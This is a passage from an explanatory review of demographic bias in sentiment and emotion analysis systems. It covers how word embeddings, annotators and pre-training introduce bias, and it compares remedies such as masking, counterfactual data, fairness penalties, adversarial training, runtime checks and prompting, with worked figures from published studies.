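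For race, by contrast, the baseline's differences all lay within a range of less than 0.002 and mostly ran in the opposite direction to those of the other submissions. It predicted slightly more anger, fear and sadness for European American names, and slightly higher valence for African American ones. The words in the training tweets therefore cannot explain why most valence systems favoured European American names. The most likely source is the other material the teams used, such as embeddings trained on far more text. A name like Latoya may hardly occur in a few thousand tweets but will occur many times in billions of words from the web. This is an inference, because nobody reran the submissions without those resources. Kiritchenko and Mohammad add that a learning method can strengthen, reverse or hide a bias in the training data.

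### Why Mexican restaurants scored lower

Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, learned from the contexts in which the word appears, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. A classifier that has learned that "illegal" is negative will therefore give low scores to words with nearby vectors, even if those words weren't in its training data.

ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google* describes how the developer Robyn Speer ran into this effect while building a sentiment system for restaurant reviews. The system ranked Mexican restaurants lower, although neither their star ratings nor the text of the reviews justified it. Speer's explanation is that web pages about immigration often use "Mexican" together with "illegal", so the system had learned that the two words have similar meanings.

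Speer later reproduced the problem with standard, freely available parts in a 2017 ConceptNet tutorial, *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. A classifier learned to separate positive from negative words using GloVe, a set of embeddings trained on web pages. It correctly classified 95% of the sentiment words it had not seen. Speer then scored whole sentences by averaging the scores of their words. Scores above zero meant positive sentiment and scores below zero meant negative. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, the Chinese version 1.41 and the Mexican version 0.39. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47.

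The last two sentences differ only in the name, which is one of four words, so the two names' scores must be 4 × 2.70 = 10.8 points apart. This is about the gap between "fragile" (−4.0) and "world-famous" (6.9).

To test whether the bias came from the embeddings, Speer replaced them and kept the list of sentiment words and the training procedure the same. The table shows the results for names typical of four groups: White, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim. The F-statistic compares the variation in scores between the groups with the variation within them, and would be around 1 if the groups did not differ.

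| Embeddings | Accuracy on unseen sentiment words | F-statistic for names |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe (web pages) | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec (news) | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 |

Changing only the embeddings changed the bias, which makes this one of the clearest causal results on sentiment systems. It does not show which property of the embeddings mattered. Speer's project had adjusted Numberbatch to remove stereotypes, but Numberbatch also draws on a knowledge graph that the other two lack. The explanation about the word "illegal" is also untested, since Speer did not remove the immigration pages and retrain the embeddings. Speer did rule out the possibility that the classifier might have been forced to assign a sentiment to neutral words because it was trained on only positive and negative ones. Adding 800 neutral words to its training made little difference.

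### Measuring how negative sentiment is shared out

Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, turned a similar procedure into a measure called relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB). They train a classifier on the embeddings of positive and negative words, then ask it how likely each identity term is to be negative. If f(kᵢ) is that probability for term kᵢ and there are t terms, each term's share of the total is

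Pᵢ = f(kᵢ) / Σ f(kⱼ)

and the measure is

RNSB = Σ Pᵢ log(t × Pᵢ)

This measures how far negative sentiment is from being spread evenly over the terms. Suppose the classifier gives three nationalities a probability of 0.2 and a fourth 0.6. Dividing each by their total gives shares of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. With natural logarithms, the result is 3 × (1/6) × log(4/6) + (1/2) × log 2 ≈ 0.14, whereas equal shares would give 0.

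Because the measure uses only shares, it ignores the overall level of negativity. Probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03 also give 0.14, although the classifier would label none of those terms negative. Four terms that each have a probability of 0.9 give 0. The highest possible value is log t, so results for lists of different lengths are not directly comparable.

Sweeney and Najafian obtained 0.62 with GloVe, 0.19 with word2vec and 0.01 with ConceptNet for terms of national origin, and 0.37, 0.10 and 0.03 for religions. ConceptNet did best, as in Speer's comparison, but GloVe did worse than word2vec, the reverse of Speer's result. Speer compared first names, while Sweeney and Najafian compared explicit terms for groups, a difference that also changed the results of template tests. Their method assumes that the list of sentiment words is unbiased.

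### Do biased embeddings predict a biased application?

RNSB passes the embeddings through a sentiment classifier, but most intrinsic measures use only the vectors. The best known, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), measures whether one set of words lies closer to certain concepts than another set does. For example, it can test whether male words lie closer to careers and female words closer to family. Researchers who try to improve embeddings often assume that a better WEAT score means a fairer application.

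Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this assumption on two tasks other than sentiment analysis: hate speech detection, in English and Spanish, and coreference resolution, which means working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. They trained embeddings with the word2vec and fastText algorithms, and made them more or less biased by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving the vectors directly. After each change, they recorded the WEAT score and the difference in the application's accuracy between groups.

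Across hundreds of models, the researchers found no general relationship between WEAT and application bias. For coreference, the two had a moderate positive correlation with word2vec but no significant correlation with fastText. For English hate speech, the share of hateful tweets that the system caught correlated positively with WEAT when the researchers had moved the vectors, but negatively when they had removed text.

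Even before these changes, the choice of embedding algorithm affected the direction of the bias. Two versions of the English detector used the same tweets and the same design but different embedding algorithms. With fastText, precision (the share of flagged tweets that were hate speech) was 10 percentage points higher for hate speech against men than against women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower.

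WEAT may have failed because its words did not match those in the application tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with matching words and found moderate to high correlations for coreference, but little or none for hate speech detection. Even with a WEAT score of 0, the coreference system had an accuracy gap of about 0.1.

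Studies of language models give similarly mixed results. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) trained five models to classify biographies and found that some intrinsic measures correlated strongly with bias in that task, while others, such as CrowS-Pairs, correlated less strongly. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that a strong correlation can depend on using the same dataset to measure both intrinsic and application bias. When the intrinsic measure used a different dataset, it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in application bias. In its review of the field, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) still lists as a known problem that an intrinsic score can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

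These results are compatible with Speer's. Speer's classifier had no information about "Mexican" except its vector, so bias in the vector directly affected the sentiment score. A system that also learns from thousands of labelled reviews may learn to give the vector less weight, or may pick up other biases from the reviews. Embeddings can therefore cause bias in a sentiment system, but a developer cannot reliably predict how biased the finished system will be from the embeddings' intrinsic bias score.

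### Annotators' opinions

Annotators can introduce bias even if the texts are balanced. Suppose they dislike a politician and rate every text that mentions this person half a point too low on a five-point scale. A model trained on those ratings will learn to lower the score whenever the name appears.

*High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) examines this problem in Polish texts. Twenty psychology students who knew Polish politics well rated 10,000 texts for six emotions, valence, and arousal (how intense the emotion is). The researchers used questions from the European Social Survey to record the annotators' political views.

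The reliability of the valence ratings was 0.60, which means that roughly 60% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the texts, and the rest from disagreement between annotators and from chance. Averaging several ratings reduces random disagreement, but it does not remove the effect of an opinion that most of the annotators share. These annotators could plausibly have shared such opinions, since their average age was 24 and 80% were women.

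A model may give a politician low scores because of how annotators labeled the training texts, or because the texts themselves were more hostile to that politician. To separate these causes, researchers could train the same model twice on the same texts, once with labels from left-wing annotators and once with labels from right-wing ones. Any consistent difference between the models would then come from the labels.

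### Pre-training and transfer between languages

Pre-training could increase or reduce bias. A model trained on a vast amount of general text may absorb stereotypes that the labelled reviews do not contain, but it may also be less likely to learn accidental patterns from a small set of reviews.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used their translated templates to compare the two effects. Their support vector machines were trained only on the Amazon reviews, yet were more biased than the pre-trained transformers in every language. This supports the 2018 finding that labelled texts alone can cause bias.

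The transformers did better partly because they made smaller errors. But the German transformer also raised the grade for the minority more often than the simpler system did, and in the average those errors offset some of the errors in the other direction. A measure that ignored direction, such as the counterfactual gap, might have shown less improvement. The experiment also changed both the model design and the use of pre-training when it replaced a support vector machine with a pre-trained transformer. Training a transformer of the same design on the reviews alone would isolate the effect of pre-training.

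Developers who work in languages with few labelled texts often use cross-lingual transfer. They start from a model pre-trained on many languages, and sometimes also train it on labelled texts in another language. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) compared such systems with ones that used a single language throughout. Across five languages, the systems with cross-lingual transfer were usually more biased, and racial bias was much more common than gender bias.

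The two studies are compatible because one compares pre-training with no pre-training and the other compares two kinds of pre-trained system. A Japanese company might reduce bias by replacing a support vector machine with a Japanese pre-trained model, then lose some of that gain by switching to a multilingual one. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez released 1,525 models, including versions saved during training, which researchers can use to trace when a bias appears.

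### Language models with no sentiment training

If a large language model gives biased answers when it works from an instruction alone, the bias must come from its earlier training or from the wording of the instruction.

In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this by assigning personas to Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotion words, without using the word. For each scenario, Llama completed a sentence such as "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". With no persona, it picked the exact word 15.2% of the time and the right one of six broad categories 87.1% of the time.

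The model was less accurate when it answered as a woman than as a man, as a Black person than as a White person, and as someone with a low income or little education than as someone with a higher income or more education. It often chose "shame" for negative emotions when answering as an Asian person, and "guilt" when answering as a Hindu. When answering as a physically disabled person, it chose "frustration" for 26.5% of all scenarios, though that was only occasionally the correct answer.

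The scenarios were the same for every persona, so the persona must have caused these differences. The persona describes the person judging the situation, so the differences are neither mention bias nor author bias in the usual sense. They matter most to a company that asks a model to label texts from a particular group's point of view.

Okawa and colleagues suggest that the model has absorbed aspects of human social perception. They compared it with 60 people, who each chose from six emotions. Black participants, like the Black personas, tended to read fear as anger, and women, like the female personas, tended to read anger as fear. Both patterns were stronger in the people than in the model. However, only 16 participants were Black, and the "correct" answer was whichever emotion GPT-4o had been told to write about. A participant who saw anger in a scenario about fear may have been responding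 to anger that was in the text.

The persona experiment does not show when Llama learned these associations. They could come from the general text used in its initial training or from the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Later training can change how a model recognises emotion. In another of Okawa and colleagues' tests, the original Mistral 7B recognised surprise 20.0% of the time, while a version with extra training on tasks such as negotiation did so 33.3% of the time.

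Törnberg also suggests that later training explains why all 19 models favoured Black and Arab names in hiring, but tested only finished models. To find the stage responsible, researchers would need to run the same test on versions of one model saved before and after each training stage.

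## What reduces the bias, and at what cost?

Developers can train a classifier to give nearly equal scores to counterfactual pairs, usually with little loss of overall accuracy. But the improvement is mostly limited to the identity terms they listed, and equal scores do not guarantee equal error rates. Most remedies also do nothing about author bias, because they change how a system treats words like "Muslim" or "she" but not how it scores different styles of writing.

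To reduce bias, a developer can change the training data or the training procedure, while a customer of a commercial service can only edit the input texts or adjust the output scores.

### Three ways to make a classifier ignore identity terms

Garg and colleagues compared three remedies, each of which starts from a list of identity terms:

- **Masking** replaces every term on the list with the same placeholder. The model can tell that a text mentions a group but not which group.
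- **Adding counterfactual copies** expands the training data with edited texts that keep the original's label. If "Some people are gay" has the label "harmless", the model also trains on a harmless "Some people are Muslim".
- **Penalising differences within pairs** leaves the texts and labels alone and changes the quantity that training minimises.

With the penalty, that quantity, called the loss, is

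Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the ordinary loss, which grows as the prediction f(x) moves away from the gold label y. x′ is a randomly chosen edited version of x, and E is the average over those versions. g(x) is the logit, log(f(x) / (1 − f(x))), which stretches differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a model gives "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. The logits are about 3.9 and −3.9, so they differ by 7.8. With λ = 0.05, this difference adds 0.39 to the loss, a tenth of the 3.9 that comes from wrongly scoring the first sentence as toxic. With λ = 5, it adds 39, and closing the gap reduces the loss far more than classifying either sentence correctly.

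### Results for toxic comments

This experiment tested toxicity detection, not sentiment analysis. Garg and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia comments with a list of 35 identity terms, then measured the counterfactual gap on harmless comments from another forum. They trained each version ten times and averaged the results. The last two columns show the average difference between groups in the share of comments the model classified correctly, one for toxic comments and the other for harmless ones.

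| Remedy | Gap, listed terms | Gap, unlisted terms | Difference on toxic comments | Difference on harmless comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Added copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

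Overall accuracy on general Wikipedia comments barely changed. Every version had a 0.962 to 0.964 chance of scoring a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. On comments that mention a listed identity term, the models with smaller gaps recognised more of the harmless comments but fewer of the toxic ones.

The strongest penalty nearly eliminated the counterfactual gap and halved the difference on harmless comments, but it raised the difference in true positive rates from 0.082 to 0.112. Equalised odds requires both differences to be zero, so the model moved closer to one requirement and further from the other. Only the weakest penalty improved all four figures, but it left half of the original counterfactual gap.

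A model can also give different groups the same score and be wrong about all of them. With masking, "Some people are gay" scored 0.61, and so did the versions with "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim". At a cut-off of 0.5, the masked model wrongly flagged all four sentences, while the original model had wrongly flagged one. The strongest penalty gave all four a score of about 0.14, below the cut-off.

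Adding copies reduced the gap least on real comments, and it widened the gap on harmless template sentences from 0.180 to 0.226. A model trained on a sentence and its copy with the same label can still score one 0.1 and the other 0.4, because both scores fall on the correct side of the cut-off. The penalty acts directly on the difference between the two scores.

Of the 83 toxic comments that the strongest penalty caused the model to miss, 27 involved asymmetric counterfactuals. Garg and colleagues tried to avoid such errors by applying the penalty only to harmless comments. With λ = 1, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, so the model had also stopped distinguishing groups where it sometimes should. This probably happened because training had made the identity terms' vectors nearly interchangeable. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same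 way, was 0.25 in the original model and 0.81 in a model with a stronger penalty on harmless comments. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model will still distinguish asymmetric pairs if those pairs are left out of training.

### Identity terms that nobody listed

The test on unlisted terms used 12 single words and three two-word phrases that the remedies had not covered. The gap for the single words fell from 0.091 to 0.090 with masking, to 0.087 with added copies and to 0.076 with the strongest penalty. The strongest penalty removed only about 16% of the gap for these words, compared with almost 99% for listed terms.

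Google's sentiment service may have had the same weakness. If it ignored the words on a list of common identity terms, as mxeddie suspects, that list omitted "demisexual". This kind of remedy helps people with less familiar identities least, and a tester who uses the developer's own list will not notice the omissions.

### Changing the training data for film reviews

Lohia applied the second remedy to sentiment, using 50,000 film reviews and a small neural network. After training the network, Lohia generated counterfactual copies of the training reviews and found those that the network classified differently from their originals. Lohia then added only these copies to the training data, with their originals' labels, and retrained the network.

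The remedy reduced the share of test reviews with at least one copy that changed class from 4.9% to 3.2%, but it also lowered accuracy by 2.7%. For every 10,000 reviews, about 170 fewer had a copy that changed class, but there were roughly 250 more errors. For gender alone, the share fell from 1.5% to 0.85%, and accuracy fell by 2.1%.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from bad copies. Lohia's list of disability terms pairs "loser", "depressed" and "problems" with the replacements "winner", "cheerful" and "solutions". If a negative review calls the hero a loser, its copy calls him a winner but keeps the negative label. Training on such copies teaches the network to ignore words that carry sentiment. The test uses the same replacements, so ignoring these words improves the network's score.

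Developers can also change how often a term appears with each label. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, tested this on a model that judges how well an advertisement matches a search. The model favoured one large retailer. Removing some of that retailer's training examples at random did not reduce its advantage, but rebalancing the examples by label did. Random removal fails because it leaves the proportion of each label roughly the same. In sentiment data, for example, if "he" appears in 80 angry tweets and 20 calm ones, deleting half of them at random leaves about 40 and 10, so about 80% of the tweets containing "he" are still angry.

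In the same study, masking company names had little effect on the trained model's accuracy in searches that weren't for a particular company, but reduced it in searches for a specific one. Masking could also make sentiment systems less accurate when the masked word carries the sentiment. Replacing "gay" with a placeholder in "That's so gay" removes the insult, while replacing "sister" in "My sister sent the soup back" leaves the sentiment unchanged.

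### Combining three commercial services

Customers who cannot retrain commercial sentiment systems can still combine several of them. Almuzaini and Singh (2020) did this with the services of Google, Amazon and IBM in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Sentiment Detection using Multiple Black Box Models*. They took 200 news headlines about violence, such as reports of a man hurting a woman, and swapped the genders of attacker and victim. Using 25 ways of naming the two genders, they produced 10,000 sentences. Annotators saw the headlines with the genders hidden, so both versions have the same gold label.

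The method gives each service a weight and chooses the weights that minimise

MSE(w) + β × (1/N) Σ (w · δᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

MSE is the mean squared error of the combined score. δᵢ lists how much each service's scores differ between the two versions of headline i, and w holds the weights. β sets how much fairness counts, and the last term keeps the weights small. The table shows the typical error and the average difference between the two versions, on a scale from −1 to 1.

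| Combination | Error | Difference between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights chosen for accuracy only | 0.536 | 0.074 |
| Simple average | 0.630 | 0.044 |
| Weights based on fairness only | 0.705 | 0.017 |
| Weights chosen with the penalty | 0.603 | 0.040 |

Compared with the most accurate combination, the penalty cut the difference by 46% and raised the error by 12%. A simple average achieved much of the same reduction, bringing the difference down to 0.044. The penalty's main advantage over the average was a lower error.

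All of these errors exceed a quarter of the scale, so none of the combinations was accurate on these headlines. The test also used the same kind of gender swap as the training and covered only headlines about violence. The method might reduce bias less in hotel reviews, and it does not address author bias.

### Correcting the word vectors

In the ConceptNet tutorial, the least biased of the three sets of embeddings was also the most accurate, so replacing the embeddings can reduce bias without lowering accuracy.

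A developer can also correct existing vectors. In *Reducing sentiment polarity for demographic attributes in word embeddings using adversarial learning*, Sweeney and Najafian (2020) aim to remove positive and negative sentiment from the vectors of identity terms. They use adversarial learning, in which one model is trained to predict sentiment from a term's vector and another is trained to adjust the vector so that the prediction fails but the rest of the word's meaning is preserved. If "Mexican" has moved close to "illegal", the correction should remove the negative sentiment but keep the word near "Italian" and "Chinese".

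Relative negative sentiment bias, the measure that Sweeney and Najafian had introduced a year earlier, is a weak check on the result because it also uses a classifier to predict sentiment from the vectors, so the correction directly targets what it detects. Intrinsic scores are unreliable guides to how a finished system behaves, so a developer would need to run the full classifier on counterfactual pairs before and after the correction. Even a perfect correction of identity terms would not help writers who don't use those terms.

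### Hiding the writer's group

Adversarial training can also target author bias. The system has an encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which predicts sentiment from those numbers. A third model, the adversary, tries to predict the writer's group from the same numbers. The encoder and classifier minimise

L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), z)

Here h is the encoder, c the classifier, adv the adversary, y the sentiment label and z the writer's group. L measures how wrong a prediction is. The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary predicts poorly, while the adversary keeps learning to predict better.

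Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested adversarial training on 166,000 tweets in African American English and standard English. They took each tweet's sentiment from its emojis, then deleted the emojis. After the training, the adversary guessed the group correctly only 49% of the time, which is no better than chance, so the method appeared to have worked perfectly.

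A new model, the attacker, was then trained on the encoder's finished output. Without adversarial training, an attacker could identify the group 64.5% of the time. With it, the attacker still succeeded 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets that the encoder had never seen. The original adversary had failed because the encoder had learned to defeat that particular adversary, while information about the group remained in the output. Adversarial training also lowered sentiment accuracy from 67.4% to 64.7%.

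If no attacker could beat chance on this balanced data, the predictions would satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds. Elazar and Goldberg prove this, but their system did not meet the condition. The attacker's success rate does not show whether the two groups' error rates moved closer together. The gap might even widen, because understanding a dialect sometimes requires recognising it. A system that cannot identify the writer's group may also be unable to distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack.

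*Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations* (2018) applied adversarial training to reviews rated on a five-point scale, and tried to hide the reviewer's gender, age and location. Hiding gender or location also made age harder to recover, which suggests that the three share some clues. But the study tested whether these attributes could be recovered using the same adversaries as in training, so its results may overstate how much the encoder had hidden.

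The balance between accuracy and fairness depends on how strongly a developer applies such a remedy. Han and colleagues compared four methods on classifying biographies by profession. Three were forms of adversarial training, and the fourth, called INLP, repeatedly removes the directions in the encoder's output that reveal the group. They judged each result by its distance from a perfect system:

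distance = √((1 − accuracy)² + (1 − fairness)²)

Each of the four methods was the best under at least one rule for choosing its strength. INLP had the smallest distance (0.419) when the researchers picked each method's most accurate version, but the largest (0.702) when they picked the fairest, because INLP's fairest version had lost so much accuracy. Researchers can therefore make almost any of these methods look best by choosing a convenient strength.

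### Checking predictions at the time of use

A customer can also test each prediction as it is made. Yang, Asyrofi and Lo (2021), in *BiasRV*, built a tool that turns an incoming text into male and female versions with BiasFinder and runs them through the sentiment system. It raises an alarm if

|pos(F) − pos(M)| > 0.10

where pos(F) and pos(M) are the shares of female and male versions that the system calls positive. To save time, the tool first tries up to four versions of each gender, and runs the rest only if those disagree.

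The tool could make gendered versions of 3,042 of 25,000 film reviews and flagged 15 of those reviews. Checking every version added nearly seven times the computing needed to score the original text. The shortcut reduced that extra work by about 74% but missed 6.7% of the biased predictions. Generating the versions took up to eight more seconds per review.

Flagging a prediction as biased does not identify the correct one. In *BiasHeal*, Yang, Jain and colleagues tried six ways of replacing a flagged prediction, such as taking the class assigned to most versions of the text. They used two transformers, one trained on full film reviews and the other on single sentences from reviews.

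| Replacement for flagged predictions | Reviews: correct out of 145 | Sentences: correct out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 22 |
| Majority class | 100 | 19 |
| Average score of all versions | 94 | 21 |
| Average of the top-scoring half of female versions | 94 | 23 |

The study reports that its best strategies improved accuracy by 2.76% (four more reviews classified correctly) and 2.85% (one more sentence). A different strategy was best each time, so a customer would not know in advance which to use. Still, most of the averaging strategies made the results consistent while losing only one to three correct answers.

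The review model classified 66% of the flagged texts correctly, compared with 93% of the others. Many of the flagged texts were probably close to the boundary between positive and negative, where any edit might change the predicted class, so some of the flags may reflect general instability rather than gender bias.

Both models were trained only on labelled texts without names or pronouns, but 145 of 6,532 reviews and 35 of 339 sentences still triggered an alarm. Keeping gendered words out of the labelled data is therefore not enough to remove the bias. The bias could come from pre-training, or the models may respond erratically to names because the labelled texts contained none.

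Replacing a prediction this way makes the versions of a flagged text agree by design, so a test with the same swaps is weak evidence of the method's quality. The method does not reduce author bias, because every version keeps the writer's style.

### Instructions and fine-tuning for language models

The cheapest remedy for a language model is an instruction. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, compared several with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further. Mistral 7B read 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs, once with a man and once with a woman, and picked from 26 emotions. The remedies were:

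- the sentence "Disregard any gender bias you have";
- two examples in which a man and a woman have the same emotions;
- a request to explain the reasoning first;
- fine-tuning on 100 other descriptions in male and female versions with the same labels.

For each emotion, a chi-square test compared how often the model chose it for men and for women. The statistic is 0 if the counts match what equal treatment would produce, and it grows as the counts move further from that. The third column is the sum of the 26 statistics.

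| Remedy | Emotions with a significant difference | Total of the statistics | Emotion labels given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 23 | 5,928 |
| Instruction | 1 | 19 | 6,312 |
| Examples | 5 | 45 | 10,310 |
| Reasoning | 1 | 23 | 17,199 |
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 8 | 11,450 |

Herbert and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduces bias and prompts do not. The number of significant emotions is weak evidence for this, because 26 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive even without bias. The fall in the total from 23 to 8 after fine-tuning is more convincing, because the model gave nearly twice as many labels, and more labels would normally make the same imbalance produce larger statistics. The rise with examples may therefore partly reflect the extra labels.

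The test compares total counts, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. It also doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that assigned "engagement" to everyone would pass. The fine-tuning data and the test data used the same kind of swap.

Instructions to avoid bias may work better on more capable models. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found them much more effective on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, though it tested decisions about people, not sentiment analysis. But in tests of difference awareness by Wang, Phan and colleagues, such instructions usually made models worse at recognising differences that mattered.

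Another kind of prompt adds demographic details to try to make the model's labels agree better with people's. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found only weak and inconsistent gains for sentiment. For Gemma and Mistral, no demographic prompt did better than leaving the details out. These prompts are therefore not a dependable way to correct for annotators who misread a group's writing.

### Reducing bias in generated text is a different task

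Huang and colleagues (2020) also set out to reduce sentiment bias, but in the text that a language model generates. Their method changes a language model that continues a sentence about one country more negatively than the same sentence about another. They use the sentiment classifier only to measure sentiment, and it can stay as biased as before.

Work on generated text shows the risk of judging a remedy by the measure it was designed to improve. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) studied messages about climate change that language models had written for men and for women. A formula scored each message's persuasiveness from its wording, including how certain it sounded and whether it used commands. A second language model rewrote the messages, a third chose which rewrites to accept, and a separate evaluator rated how different the two messages in each final pair seemed.

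Reducing the gap in the formula's scores made the pairs differ more, on average, in assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth, according to two families of evaluator. A developer who checked only the formula would have reported success. The same could happen if a developer trains a sentiment classifier on one list of swaps and tests it on the same list, without checking unlisted terms or error rates for different groups of writers.
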